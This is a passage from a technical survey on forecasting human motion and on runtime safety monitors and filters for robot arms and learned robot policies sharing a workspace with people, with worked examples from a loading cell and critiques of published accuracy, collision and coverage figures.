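TransFusion takes 1.12 s to make a forecast on a gaming graphics card. If the protective stop in the loading cell had to wait for the forecast, the separation distance would grow by 2.9 m. SwiftDiff, a faster model that Tian, Zheng and Liang (2024) present in *Bayesian-Optimized One-Step Diffusion Model with Knowledge Distillation*, reduces the time to 0.011 s, which would add about 0.03 m.

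Distillation means training a new network, the student, to copy the output of an existing one, the teacher. Here the teacher is a 20-step version of TransFusion. Both networks receive the same past movement and starting noise, and the student learns to produce in one step what the teacher produces in 20. A diffusion model that takes one large step normally returns the average of all possible futures. The student can avoid this because the teacher supplies a particular future for each starting noise.

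Tian and colleagues distilled the model twice. The first student had the same architecture as TransFusion and started from its trained weights. This student then served as the teacher for a smaller network without the slow attention layers. They used an automatic search to set the number and width of the layers and the learning rate.

SwiftDiff is about as accurate as its teacher model. Its best-of-50 error is 0.360 m (against 0.358 m), its median error is slightly lower, and its worst error is 4% higher. Its diversity is 5% lower. None of these figures would change noticeably if SwiftDiff no longer predicted a motion that appeared in one of every thousand of the teacher's samples, such as the reach under the robot's arm. An engineer could check for this by running both models on a recording in which a part has just fallen and comparing how often each predicts that reach.

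### What a written description adds

People's movements are hard to predict more than a second or two ahead without knowing what they are trying to do. *MDMP* (Bringer, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) therefore gives a diffusion model a sentence describing the action as well as 2.5 s of movement. The paper trains the model on HumanML3D, which contains 14,616 movements with about three written descriptions each, and measures its errors with and without the sentence.

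| Mean joint error in mm after | 0.5 s | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 5.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement and text | 112 | 187 | 342 | 475 | 705 |
| Movement only | 100 | 187 | 359 | 529 | 902 |

The text makes the forecast slightly worse at half a second, makes no difference at one second, and reduces the error by 22% at 5.5 seconds. It would not help a robot that has to stop within 0.4 s. It might help the robot decide which part to fetch next, although an average error of 0.7 m is large for a shared bench.

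The benefit at long range is probably smaller in practice, because the sentences in the test describe the whole movement, including the part the model has to predict. One describes a person walking slowly in a clockwise circle and then stopping. In their own laboratory, Bringer and colleagues assigned expected actions to keyboard keys that the worker or an observer can press. They acknowledge that this is a burden and that people don't script every action in advance.

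A description could also mislead the model in the cycles that matter most, when the worker departs from the work instruction. If the instruction for the loading cell is "put the part in the tray", the text will bias the forecast towards the tray even while the worker is bending down for a dropped part.

Bringer and colleagues draw zones around the head, hands and feet to show where each is likely to be. They compared three ways of sizing the zones, and the spread between several sampled predictions of the motion matched the real errors best. The radius is the average standard deviation of the samples, which without calibration does not guarantee that a zone will contain the joint, although they describe the zones as guaranteed to do so.

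### A density from an invertible network

ProbHMI, the flow-based forecaster by Ma and colleagues, gives a probability density for each predicted pose. An invertible network converts every pose into a code. A small recurrent network takes the poses so far and predicts a Gaussian distribution for the next code. The software samples a code, converts it back into a pose, adds that pose to the history and repeats this for the next frame.

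The invertible network is simple enough to undo by hand. Each layer splits the body into two groups of joints, such as upper and lower body, with features h₁ and h₂. It leaves h₁ alone and adds something computed from h₁ to the other group:

h₂′ = h₂ + A·h₁·W

A records which joints are connected, and W holds the learned weights. Subtracting the same term recovers h₂. Because the layer shifts h₂ without stretching it, the determinant in the flow formula is 1, and the density of a pose equals the Gaussian density of its code. Multiplying the densities of successive frames gives the density of a whole movement.

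ProbHMI takes little compute and has only 0.36 million parameters, compared with 28 million for HumanMAC. Its best-of-50 error (0.364 m) is about the same as HumanMAC's. However, its Gaussian for each frame has only one peak, so a single frame can't represent both the hand going to the tray and the hand going to the bin. The choice can only appear over several frames, as the sampled hand drifts to one side or the other.

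Ma and colleagues also checked whether the predicted spread matches reality. For each test movement, they collected others that had begun in a similar way, ranked how those had continued, and compared the ranking with the model's percentiles. The match was good at the four percentiles they checked (50th, 45th, 40th and 25th), but a reach that happens in 0.1% of cycles lies far outside that range. They excluded any movement with fewer than 50 similar ones to have enough data for the ranking, which removes the unusual movements.

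### Forecasts that take the robot into account

The forecasters described so far use information only about the person, but in a shared workspace the person is also watching the robot. *InteRACT* (Kedia, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a person and a robot reaching for two objects on a shelf. A model that doesn't account for the robot may predict that the person is equally likely to reach for either object, in which case the robot treats neither as safe to reach for. If the model's input includes the robot's plan to take the can on the right, it can predict that the person will take the pepper.

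InteRACT therefore also takes the robot gripper's target position as an input. Data is hard to get because few recordings show people working next to a robot that already moves sensibly.

Kedia and colleagues worked around this problem by first training their model on data from pairs of people, using one person's future pose in place of the robot's plan. They then fine-tuned it on 217 short episodes in which a person in a motion-capture suit steered a robot arm next to a partner. Because they recorded the operator's body as well as the arm, they could train the network to represent an arm pose and the matching human pose in nearly the same way. Their model predicted people's movements better than models that ignore the robot. The team published the recordings as part of the Collaborative Manipulation Dataset (CoMaD), which covers kitchen tasks such as handing over objects and stirring a pot.

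*Adaptive Interaction Network for Human Motion Prediction During Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Lin and Cui, 2026) tests how much the robot's movement helps in predicting the person's. The network forecasts a single future for the person. One branch processes the person's past movement and the other the robot's. The branches exchange information at a fine scale, for details such as a hand near the gripper, and at a coarse scale, for whether the person and the robot are approaching or moving apart. The network weights the two scales according to the situation.

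The three datasets used are CoMaD, CHICO and HARPER. CHICO, from *Pose Forecasting in Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sampieri, D'Amely di Melendugno and colleagues, 2022), shows 20 operators working at a bench with a robot arm. HARPER, from *Exploring 3D Human Pose Estimation and Forecasting from the Robot's Perspective* (2024), shows 17 people with a four-legged robot in 15 kinds of interaction, 10 of which involve touching it.

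| Dataset | Recorded time | Error at 0.4 s, person only → with robot | Error at 1 s, person only → with robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoMaD | 60 min | 21.7 → 20.9 mm | 47.1 → 46.7 mm |
| CHICO | 113 min | 46.6 → 45.8 mm | 81.0 → 78.7 mm |
| HARPER | 41 min | 30.4 → 29.3 mm | 103.7 → 100.1 mm |

Adding the robot's past movement as an input reduces the error of Liu and colleagues' network by less than 4% in every case. Some other models got worse when Liu and colleagues gave them the same input, and one model's error at one second on CHICO rose from 88 mm to 120 mm. Their own network receives only the robot's past movement and has to infer where the robot is going, even though a real controller has access to the robot's plan. Supplying the plan, as in InteRACT, might help more.

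Differences of a few millimetres shouldn't decide which forecaster an engineer picks. The three best models in Liu and colleagues' comparison have errors within 2 mm of each other when predicting one second ahead, but the true poses in CHICO, which Sampieri and colleagues estimated from three cameras, have an average error of 25 mm.

The average over joints also obscures errors in hand position. People in CHICO mostly move their arms while their hips stay nearly still. A forecast with an error of 40 mm at 14 of the 15 joints and 620 mm at one wrist would have a mean error of (14 × 40 + 620)/15 = 78.7 mm, the same as the best result in the table.

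CHICO contains 226 real collisions between the arm and an operator, which allows a test closer to the purpose of a safety system. Sampieri and colleagues forecast the person's movement one second ahead and checked whether it crossed the known path of the robot. This detected collisions with an F1 score of 0.64 out of 1. The same check on the measured poses found every collision without a false alarm, so the errors come from the forecast. A safety engineer would need to know how many of these errors were missed collisions and how many were false alarms, which the F1 score doesn't show. A score of 0.64 could mean that the forecaster caught all the collisions but more than half of its alarms were false, or that it raised no false alarms but missed 53% of the collisions.

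### When the robot acts on the forecast

Kedia and colleagues call the relation between the two partners a chicken-or-egg problem because the robot's plan depends on what the person will do, which in turn depends on the robot's plan. Conditioning the forecast on the robot's plan lets the robot compare its options, but it can also make the robot too assertive. In many of the CoMaD recordings, the person waits when the robot moves first. A planner that learns this pattern can treat the way as clear whenever the robot goes first.

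Recordings of a worker beside an operator-controlled arm may not show how the worker would respond to a robot's plan, because the operator could see the worker. Suppose the worker looks up and waits for the arm in half of all cycles, but reaches without looking up in the other half. If the operator moves the arm first only when the worker is looking up, the worker will wait in every recorded cycle where the arm goes first. A robot that always went first would meet a reaching hand in half of all cycles. To find out how workers respond to a plan, an engineer has to choose the plan at random in some trials, with the arm slow enough that contact is harmless.

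Acting on forecasts also changes the data. If the robot stops because the forecaster predicted a collision, no collision happens, and in the log the prediction looks like a false alarm. A model retrained on that log could learn that such approaches are harmless.

Workers may also reach under the arm for dropped parts more often once they notice that it always stops for a hand. If they did so in 0.5% of loading cycles instead of 0.1%, the arm would have to stop for a hand 0.6 times an hour instead of 0.12. Tests on CHICO and HARPER can't show such effects, because the robot in those recordings wasn't responding to the forecasts under test.

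### Sudden movements, hidden joints and unfamiliar people

These experiments come closest to testing sudden movement in a group of HARPER recordings in which a walking person collides with the robot. When people backed into the robot, Liu and colleagues' network had an error of 59 mm at 0.4 s and 209 mm at 1 s, about twice its average for the whole dataset. When they followed the robot in a circle and avoided it, the error was 12 mm and 40 mm. Liu and colleagues attribute the larger errors to abrupt transitions and name them as a limitation. Similarly, in a CHICO example that Sampieri and colleagues illustrate, the forecast follows the operator's arm closely until the robot hits it, then becomes erratic.

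People in the crash recordings were acting out a collision, which isn't the same as tripping. None of the experiments described here measured forecasting error during a stumble, or when a hand shoots out to catch a falling part. An engineer could stage the falling part in the loading cell with the robot arm locked, and compare the forecaster with a frozen pose on those reaches alone, because they hardly affect the usual average. If a forecaster missed the wrist by 0.8 m in every reach under the robot arm, its average wrist error over all cycles would rise by only 0.8 mm.

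Occlusion has had more attention, since the arm or the bench in a robot cell often hides part of the worker from the camera. Tian and colleagues describe an earlier diffusion model, TCD, that fills in missing joints with noise, though its developers trained a separate model for each pattern of missing data. Thumm and colleagues give more weight in training to joints that the camera sees poorly. When a monitor flags a camera image as unusual, their software discards the new pose and substitutes the one it had forecast earlier. On Human3.6M, this let the system resume after three good frames instead of 50, and the average error rose by 2%.

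The same substitution could be a problem when a person stumbles. If the monitor flags the movement itself as unusual, the software reuses its previous forecast, which was made before the person tripped and extends 0.4 s ahead. The robot in the loading cell could have stopped completely in that time.

Neither the representation nor the tests account for carried objects. Operators in the CHICO dataset handle light plastic parts, heavy tiles and a hammer, but the dataset describes each operator only by 15 body joints. Even a perfect forecast of those joints wouldn't show where the edge of a tile will be, so the robot arm might hit the tile and push it into the person holding it.

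Researchers test on people whom the model hasn't seen. Liu and colleagues trained on 14 of the operators in CHICO, used two for tuning and tested on four. TransFusion's results on Human3.6M come from two test actors, and Thumm and colleagues' results come from one. All of these test subjects performed the same tasks in the same place as the people in the training data, and one or two people are too few to show how much the error varies from person to person. A worker with a limp or a stiff shoulder, or one at the end of a night shift, may move in ways that no one in the recordings did.

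## Predicting what a learned robot policy will do near people

When Sampieri and colleagues checked their forecasts for collisions, they already knew the robot's path, so they only had to predict the person's movement. A pre-programmed arm's path is known in advance because the arm repeats it every cycle. An arm that runs a learned policy generates its motion from camera images as it moves, so engineers have to forecast its path as well.

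Many of these policies are generative models. Like TransFusion, a diffusion policy starts from random noise and removes it step by step, but it produces a short sequence of robot commands, called an action chunk, instead of a human movement. Many VLA policies work in much the same way. The robot carries out the first part of the chunk, takes new images and generates another chunk. Different starting noise can produce different motion in the same scene. Fixing the random seed doesn't make the path predictable, because no two camera images are identical and a small change in the image can change the motion.

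Suppose a learned policy controls the arm in the loading cell. In 98% of cycles the arm passes behind the second bin, and in the other 2% it passes in front, where the worker reaches in. An engineer who watches 100 cycles has a 13% chance of never seeing the arm pass in front. If the arm's path doesn't depend on what the worker does, then in 0.2% of cycles, or about twice a shift, the arm will pass in front while the worker is using that bin.

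The protective separation distance still applies, because the formula uses the arm's speed and stopping distance but not its path. However, something outside the policy has to enforce the 1.0 m/s speed limit, and the engineer can no longer assume that the arm will stay out of any part of the space it can reach.

### How learned policies behave around an active person

Zhou, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *HARP-Bench*, tested learned policies in a simulated workspace shared with an active person. The benchmark has 37 tasks in four groups:

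- Cueing (7 tasks): the person's behaviour shows the robot what to do. For example, someone drinks from a cup and the robot should refill it.
- Contribution (10 tasks): the person does part of the job, such as stacking one of three bowls.
- Interruption (10 tasks): the person picks up an object that the robot is about to use, and the robot has to wait.
- Co-presence (10 tasks): the person does unrelated work nearby.

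The researchers trained four policies on 300 demonstrations per task and ran each policy 100 times on every task. ACT and Diffusion Policy imitate demonstrations, while π0 and SmolVLA are vision-language-action (VLA) policies. For comparison, they also wrote two expert programs that receive the exact positions of all objects. One also receives the person's pose and current activity. A run counts as a success only if the robot finishes the task without touching the person.

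| Controller | Success, all tasks | Success, interruption | Success, co-presence | Runs with a collision | Time within 10 cm of the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with full information | 99% | 100% | 98% | 0% | 5.7% |
| Expert without information about the person | 48% | 0% | 97% | 29.9% | 9.4% |
| π0 | 19% | 9% | 31% | 20.7% | 8.8% |
| ACT | 10% | 9% | 18% | 10.2% | 8.0% |
| Diffusion Policy | 9% | 6% | 13% | 17.4% | 9.5% |
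| SmolVLA | 6% | 3% | 9% | 21.4% | 9.3% |

π0 succeeded most often, but it hit the person in twice as many runs as ACT. ACT may owe part of its lower collision rate to getting stuck before it reaches the person's hands. The expert without information about the person handles objects far better than any learned policy, yet it had the most collisions. Making a policy more skilful without making it more aware of people could therefore cause more collisions.

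The same job can become much harder when the person takes part. π0 stacked three bowls in 93% of runs when the person was doing something else nearby, in 32% when the person picked up one of the bowls, and in 2% when the person stacked one. In another task, the person offered the robot a kitchen knife to put away, and none of the four policies succeeded in 100 attempts.

Zhou and colleagues attribute 60–66% of the learned policies' failures to poor handling of objects or poor recovery after the person intervened, and 22–27% to collisions. The collision share looks too high for ACT and Diffusion Policy, whose collision rates could account for at most 11% and 19% of their failures.

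The simulated collision rate of 10.2% of cycles would mean about 12 collisions an hour in the loading cell, but it can't be used as a forecast because many of the tasks deliberately put the person in the robot's way and the simulator counts any touch, however gentle, as a collision. The researchers chose the 10 cm limit themselves, and it is much too short to serve as a protective distance because an arm moving at 1.0 m/s in the loading cell travels 0.25 m before it stops.

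The simulated people replay movements recorded from actors and other volunteers, and a script controls when they act. In the interruption tasks, the gripper's position triggers the person's movement. The simulated person can't flinch or step back when the arm approaches, so real people might avoid some of the collisions that occur in simulation. Real people might also make sudden movements that the scripts don't include.

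Zhou and colleagues also ran ACT on a real arm that puts objects in a bin, after training it entirely on simulated demonstrations. In 30 trials per setting, a policy trained without people succeeded 40% of the time when working alone, 13% when a person did part of the job, and never when a person interrupted. Training on demonstrations that included a person raised the success rate on the shared job from 13% to 33%, though the difference could be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.13), and didn't help with interruptions. The researchers left out co-presence because they couldn't measure the distance between person and robot precisely, so we can learn little about safety from the experiment.

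### Measuring a policy's disagreement with itself

One way to anticipate trouble is to sample several action chunks for the same images and measure how much they differ, for instance by summing the variances of all the commands. Wide variation may mean that the policy hasn't learned to handle the situation. STAC, which Agia and others introduced in 2024, instead compares chunks over time. Successive chunks overlap, so it can check whether the new ones continue the motion the previous ones began.

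*SAFE* (2025) compared several such measures for VLA policies on simulated tasks that the detectors had not been tuned on. With 10 samples per step, the variance measure gave a failed run a higher score than a successful one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. STAC reached 65% on the policies it could be used with. Drawing 10 samples slowed two of the policies by factors of 1.5 and 2.2.

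STAC normally uses more samples. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, ran it with 256 per step, which took 1.45 s. Waiting that long to trigger the protective stop in the loading cell would add 3.8 m to the separation distance. The warnings also came late, at 352 steps on average in a task that a successful robot finished in an average of 151. Varying the alarm threshold during a run cut the average detection time to 119 steps.

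Disagreement among the sampled chunks is also an unreliable sign of danger. The variance is high if half of them pass to the left of an empty tray and half to the right, even though nobody is at risk, and it is close to zero if all 256 go straight through the worker's hand.

The robot carries out only one chunk, and its commands are computed before the arm moves. Software can therefore check the actual plan for the next fraction of a second instead of estimating it from samples. Sampling is more useful for later chunks, which depend on images the cameras haven't taken yet.

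### Detectors that learn from past runs

Xu and colleagues' own method, FAIL-Detect, learns only from successful runs. They train a flow-matching network to turn an observation O (image features and the robot's joint positions) into Gaussian noise. During operation, the network f takes one large step, and the size of the result is the score:

Z = O + f(O, 0), score = ‖Z‖²

Xu and colleagues say that Z resembles a sample of the noise when the observation is familiar. In theory, Z should instead be close to zero, because one large step returns the average of the noise. Either way, a high score suggests that the observation is unlike those from successful runs. Computing the score takes about 0.04 s.

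Conformal prediction sets the threshold so that at most 5% of successful runs should raise an alarm. The best score in each setting had a balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raise no alarm. If exactly 5% of successes raised an alarm, a balanced accuracy of 76% would mean that the detector caught only 57% of failures.

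The 5% limit applies only to runs like those used to set the threshold. Most detectors did worse when the researchers kept the old threshold but changed the starting conditions on the real robots, for example by crumpling the towel or using one of a new colour. At times the detectors flagged most runs, including nearly all the successful ones. A worker in an unfamiliar jacket might have the same effect.

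*SAFE* instead detects failures from the VLA policy's internal features. In its experiments, these features looked similar across different tasks when a policy was failing. A small network trained on successful and failed runs turns the features into a failure score in under 1 ms. On unseen simulated tasks, the better of two versions gave a failed run a higher score than a successful one 78% of the time.

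Both detectors mostly detect failures that have already begun. In the published examples, the alarm comes when an object slips out of the gripper, when a fold fails, or after the robot freezes. This is early enough to rescue the task but too late if the failure is an injury, such as a crushed finger. The training labels also record only whether the robot finished its task, so a robot that brushed the worker's hand and then put the part in the right place would count as a success.

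### Predicting the outcome before the arm moves

Several monitors from 2026 use a world model to predict what an action chunk would do before the arm carries it out. *ContactGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that predicts image features and cancels the chunk before contact if those features suggest a failure. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) combines a similar prediction with a detector for failures already under way.

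*WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a policy that contains a small video model. For each proposed chunk, the video model generates a low-resolution picture of the outcome. A separate network, Safe-Guard, computes a risk score from this picture, the current images, the robot's state and the commands. If the score is too high, the arm retreats slightly and the policy proposes another chunk. The check takes 32 ms, which would add about 0.08 m to the separation distance in the loading cell if the protective stop had to wait for it.

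Shan and colleagues labelled their roughly 25,000 training examples by physical events, such as a collision with the table or a dropped object, so finishing the task was no longer enough for a "safe" label. In new scenes from the training tasks, Safe-Guard cut the share of hazardous trials from 27.0% to 10.8% without lowering task success. A monitor modelled on *ContactGuard* reached 15.3% while rejecting chunks equally often. In 60 trials on a real arm, staged hazards fell from 43 to 6, a remaining hazard rate of about 4% to 21% at 95% confidence. The training data include a knife moving towards a person's hand, but the robot causes the danger in such cases, which is a different problem from a worker suddenly reaching under the arm.

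Checking one chunk at a time can miss a danger until it is too late to avoid. Suppose the arm in the loading cell is moving at 1.0 m/s towards a stationary hand 0.10 m away. The arm has not touched the hand yet, but it needs 0.15 m to brake, so it will hit the hand whatever it does. Reachability analysis, a method from control theory, finds such states. It normally requires equations for how the robot and its surroundings move, which are hard to write for a soft bag or a pile of parts.

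Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, replaced the equations with a world model. An encoder compresses the camera images into a list of numbers z, called the latent state, and the world model predicts the next state z′ for each possible action a. A classifier trained on labelled images gives a safety margin ℓ(z), which is negative if a failure is visible. The software then learns a value V that satisfies

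V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max_a E[V(z′)]}

V is the smallest safety margin the robot can expect from now on if it always takes the safest action. In the example with the hand, ℓ is still positive but V is already negative. Before each step, a safety filter predicts the state the policy's action would lead to. If V in that state is above a small positive threshold, the filter allows the action; otherwise, it substitutes its best estimate of the safest action.

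In a simulated task, a robot had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. In one run, V turned negative at step 14, when the neighbouring blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected a failure only at step 28, after they had fallen. Even step 14 was too late to save the blocks, because a negative V means that no action will help. The filter therefore has to act while V is still slightly positive. Over 50 trials, the filter reduced the share of trials with a fallen block from 36% to 20%.

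Nakamura and colleagues also had a real arm lift an open bag of Skittles. A policy trained on bad demonstrations spilled sweets in about 73% of 15 runs, and the filter reduced this to about 26%. The filter still worked with Skittles bags of other colours but failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag. The researchers suspect that the encoder represented the bags as similar, but the world model hadn't learned how the stiffer M&M's bags move.

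| Monitor | Input | Output | When the warning comes | False alarms | People in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | Many sampled chunks | Inconsistency score | Often after a successful run would have ended | Depends on the threshold | None |
| Xu and colleagues | Image features and robot state | Unfamiliarity score | Usually as the failure happens | 5% target; nearly 100% in some changed scenes | One person pulling a towel |
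| *SAFE* | The policy's internal features | Failure score | Usually as the failure happens, sometimes earlier | Depends on the threshold | None |
| Shan and colleagues | Images, robot state, chunk and predicted outcome | Risk score | Before the chunk starts; examples look 0.64 s ahead | No loss of task success | Hands in staged scenes |
| Nakamura and colleagues | Images, robot state and proposed action | Safety value and substitute action | Just before failure becomes unavoidable | 2.7% of safe states in a simple driving test | A remote operator |

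One difficulty in applying the reachability method to a shared workspace is that the world model and the classifier need examples of failures. Nakamura and colleagues could spill sweets 150 times for their training data, but examples of crushed hands would have to come from dummies or simulation. Another difficulty is that the formula averages over what might happen next. If V is +1 when the worker reaches for the tray or the second bin and −1 when they reach under the arm, the average is 0.998, and the filter would let the arm continue at full speed. Nakamura and colleagues note that one could use the worst of several sampled outcomes instead, but a batch of 50 would usually miss the reach under the arm.

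### When the predicted outcome is wrong

A world model can predict a safe outcome for a dangerous action. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car that must stay out of a forbidden area, where the training data never showed it. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove in, the car jumped to a safe place in the generated images. A model trained on data that never showed a hand under the robot arm might likewise show the hand back at the tray.

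Searching for the best action makes such errors more harmful. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a search can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose 20 possible actions are all dangerous and the model has an independent 5% chance of wrongly rating each one as safe. There is then a 64% chance that at least one looks safe, in which case the search will pick a dangerous action.

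The encoder can also discard details that distinguish safe states from unsafe ones. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe and an unsafe state can share a latent state, so the filter has to treat them alike. This could happen if a workpiece hid the worker's fingers from the camera.

Seo and colleagues try to detect unreliable predictions by training several networks to predict the next latent state and measuring their disagreement:

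u = H(average of the predicted distributions) − average of H(each predicted distribution)

H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If five networks all predict the same broad distribution, u is zero, because they agree that the outcome is random. If they make five equally narrow predictions that don't overlap, u is log 5, or about 1.6. Their filter treats any state where u exceeds a threshold set on ordinary runs as a failure to be avoided.

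In a simulated test, a robot had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, with 1,000 starting positions. It failed in 41% of trials without a filter, 30% with an ordinary latent safety filter, and 20% with the uncertainty check added. With the check, however, the filter overrode the policy 38% of the time, compared with 7% for the ordinary filter, and 8% of trials ended with the task unfinished.

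Networks trained on the same data can also agree on a wrong answer. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery patch to a simulated driving task. The patch made the car go 1.5 times as fast as in training, but the measured disagreement between the networks barely changed, and the car crashed.

Their filter compares each predicted latent state with the one the encoder infers from the next camera image. It considers a wider range of states around the next prediction when recent errors are larger, and acts on the lowest V in that range. In the driving task, the error rose sharply on the slippery patch, and the filter steered away in time. They also made 480 runs with a real arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the world model received camera images 10 frames late, their filter rescued twice as many failing runs as the best competing filter. Each step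 took about 40 ms, roughly twice as long as with the other filters.

The statistical guarantee is loose. With the settings from the simulated arm experiment, it allows the true state to fall outside the range in up to 47% of the steps of a 100-step run. The filter also reacts only after a prediction has gone wrong. If a part falls in the loading cell and the model predicts that the worker will reach for the tray, the error appears only once the worker starts to bend. At 15 frames a second, waiting for one new image and computing the response takes about 0.11 s, during which the worker and the arm could move 0.28 m closer together.

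Neither group tested its filter with a person within the arm's reach. A person would cause more prediction errors even when nothing was wrong. If the model expected the worker to reach toward the tray every time, the error would rise whenever the worker turned to the second bin, and the filter might slow the arm unnecessarily in one cycle out of ten.

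## Uncertainty estimates and statistical bounds on forecasts

A forecast in the loading cell can be wrong for two reasons. When a reach begins, the hand may still go to the tray or to the second bin, and even a perfect model couldn't predict which. This uncertainty, called aleatoric, comes from the person. A model may also forecast badly because its training data has no examples of people crouching for a dropped part. This is epistemic uncertainty, and recording more people crouching would reduce it. *Toward Reliable Human Pose Forecasting with Uncertainty* (2023) separated the two in pose forecasting and built prior knowledge about the aleatoric part into the training.

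If the worker has not yet chosen between the two places, the robot can plan around both. If the model lacks the relevant training, however, its list of places may be incomplete, so the robot should slow down or stop.

### Spread, covariance and disagreement

The simplest uncertainty estimate is the standard deviation of the endpoints of sampled forecasts. If 90% of the sampled hands go to the tray and 10% to the second bin, 0.8 m away, the standard deviation is 0.24 m. This spread reflects only the ambiguity the model has learned. If the training data contained no reaches under the arm, all the samples may end at the tray even when the worker is already bending down.

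To compare sample spread with other measures, Bringer and colleagues ranked the predicted joints by uncertainty, removed the most uncertain ones first, and checked how quickly the remaining error fell. This test checks only the ranking, so dividing every uncertainty by ten would not change the result, even though it would make the zones around the worker's hands ten times too small.

Other forecasters predict a mean position for each joint and a covariance matrix C, which describes how far the joint is likely to be from that mean in each direction. Training minimises

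½ log|C| + ½ dᵀC⁻¹d

where d is the actual error. The first term penalises needlessly large covariances, and the second penalises errors that are large for the covariance predicted. The network thus learns how big its errors usually are in situations like those in its training data. In an unfamiliar situation, the covariance is as much of a guess as the position.

Ensembles, like the one in Seo and colleagues' safety filter, aim to estimate epistemic uncertainty by measuring how much several networks disagree. Monte Carlo dropout, a variant that needs less compute, runs one network several times with random parts switched off. *SPARC* (Hossain, Teusch and Müller, 2026) points out that both methods need repeated passes through a network and can still fail when conditions change.

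Their own method needs only one pass. It summarises the current movement as a list of features φ and calculates

κ = 1 + φᵀΛ⁻¹φ

where the matrix Λ adds up the features seen in training. The software then multiplies the predicted covariance by κ. Suppose one feature stands for reaching sideways and another for crouching, and both diagonal entries of Λ start at 1. After 10,000 sideways reaches and one crouch, each with a feature value of 1, the entries are 10,001 and 2. Another sideways reach gets κ = 1.0001 and another crouch gets κ = 1.5. If there had been no crouch in training at all, κ would be 2, which widens the predicted region by only 41%. That is a modest allowance for a movement the forecaster knows nothing about.

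On Human3.6M, the 10% of cases with the highest κ had 1.79 times the average error, so κ does identify harder cases. Hossain and colleagues caution that κ depends on the features the network has learned and isn't a universal detector of unfamiliar inputs.

None of these estimates is calibrated by default. A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. For example, its 99% regions should contain the outcome 99% of the time. The spread of samples reflects every error in the learned distribution. Predicted covariances can be converted to probabilities only if the errors are normally distributed, and no formula converts disagreement among five networks into the probability that all five are wrong.

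### Turning past errors into a bound

Conformal prediction uses held-out data to size prediction sets so that they reach a chosen coverage. In the split version, an engineer runs the forecaster on recordings not used in training and scores each case, for example by the distance between the predicted and actual hand positions.

Suppose there are 999 scores and the engineer accepts an error rate of 1%. The software sorts the scores and takes the 990th smallest, say 0.18 m. It then draws a sphere of that radius around each new forecast. If the new case is like the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to hold any rank when sorted with the other 999. The hand lands outside the sphere only if the new score is one of the 10 largest of the 1,000, which has a 1% chance.

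For n calibration scores and an error rate ε, the position to take is

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Nothing here depends on how the forecaster works or how its errors are distributed. A bad forecaster gets the same coverage as a good one, but with larger spheres.

Coverage of 99.99% needs at least 9,999 calibration cases. With exactly 9,999, the formula selects the largest score, so a single bad camera image could set the size of every sphere. With 9,998, the formula requires the 9,999th smallest score, which doesn't exist. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard convention of adding an infinite score to the list. The bound then becomes infinite, and the robot has to plan for the hand being anywhere.

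The guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration sets an engineer might have collected. With a particular set of 9,999 independent cases, there is a 14% chance that the true miss rate is more than double the target. To be 99% sure of a miss rate no higher than 1 in 10,000, an engineer would need about 46,000 independent cases and would still have to use the largest score.

Fixed spheres are wasteful because some forecasts are much safer than others. Thumm and colleagues therefore divide each error by the uncertainty the model had predicted:

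score = ‖d‖ / √λ_max(C)

Here λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance, so its square root is the standard deviation in the most uncertain direction. If the calibrated threshold were 9, a clearly visible hand with a predicted standard deviation of 0.02 m would get a sphere of radius 0.18 m, and a partly hidden hand with 0.05 m would get one of radius 0.45 m. The predicted covariance no longer has to be accurate in absolute terms, but it does have to be larger where errors are larger.

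A sphere works well when the hand has one likely destination. At the start of a reach, when the average endpoint lies 0.32 m to the left, a sphere centred there needs a radius of 0.72 m to include the second bin, and the hand never enters most of that volume.

### What a percentage refers to

A coverage figure means little unless the reader knows what has to fall inside the set. Hossain and colleagues' 95% coverage applies to each coordinate separately. A 15-joint skeleton forecast in 3D over 25 frames has 1,125 coordinates, so on average about 56 of them would lie outside their intervals.

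*CRISP* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is stricter, requiring every joint to stay inside its region for the entire forecast. The simplest way to achieve this is to divide the permitted error among the time steps. With a 10% error rate and 25 steps, each step may fail only 0.4% of the time. This is more cautious than necessary, because a forecast that is wrong at one step is usually wrong at the next. On Human3.6M, this method covered 98% of movements instead of the intended 90%.

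Wei and colleagues measure how errors at different times occur together and set all the thresholds jointly. Their regions also account for the skeleton, because errors at neighbouring joints tend to occur together. They assume the shared part of the error falls as e^(−D/φ), where D is the distance between two joints along the skeleton and φ controls how fast it falls, and they combine this with the correlations measured in recordings. The regions covered 90.3% of movements with about a quarter of the volume.

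They also tested collision warnings on CHICO, the dataset of people working beside a robot arm. Sampieri and colleagues' forecaster alone gave a warning for 47% of collisions, and 82% of its warnings were correct. Also issuing a warning when the calibrated region around a wrist overlapped the danger zone raised the share of collisions caught to 68% but lowered the share of correct warnings to 65%. For every 100 collisions, that means 21 more caught and about 26 more false alarms.

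The system still missed almost a third of collisions, even though its regions were designed to contain 90% of movements. One reason may be that Wei and colleagues measured coverage on recordings without collisions, whereas people who have just been hit move differently. The warning rule also required at least 20% of a wrist's region to overlap the danger zone, so a collision at the edge of the region might not have triggered a warning.

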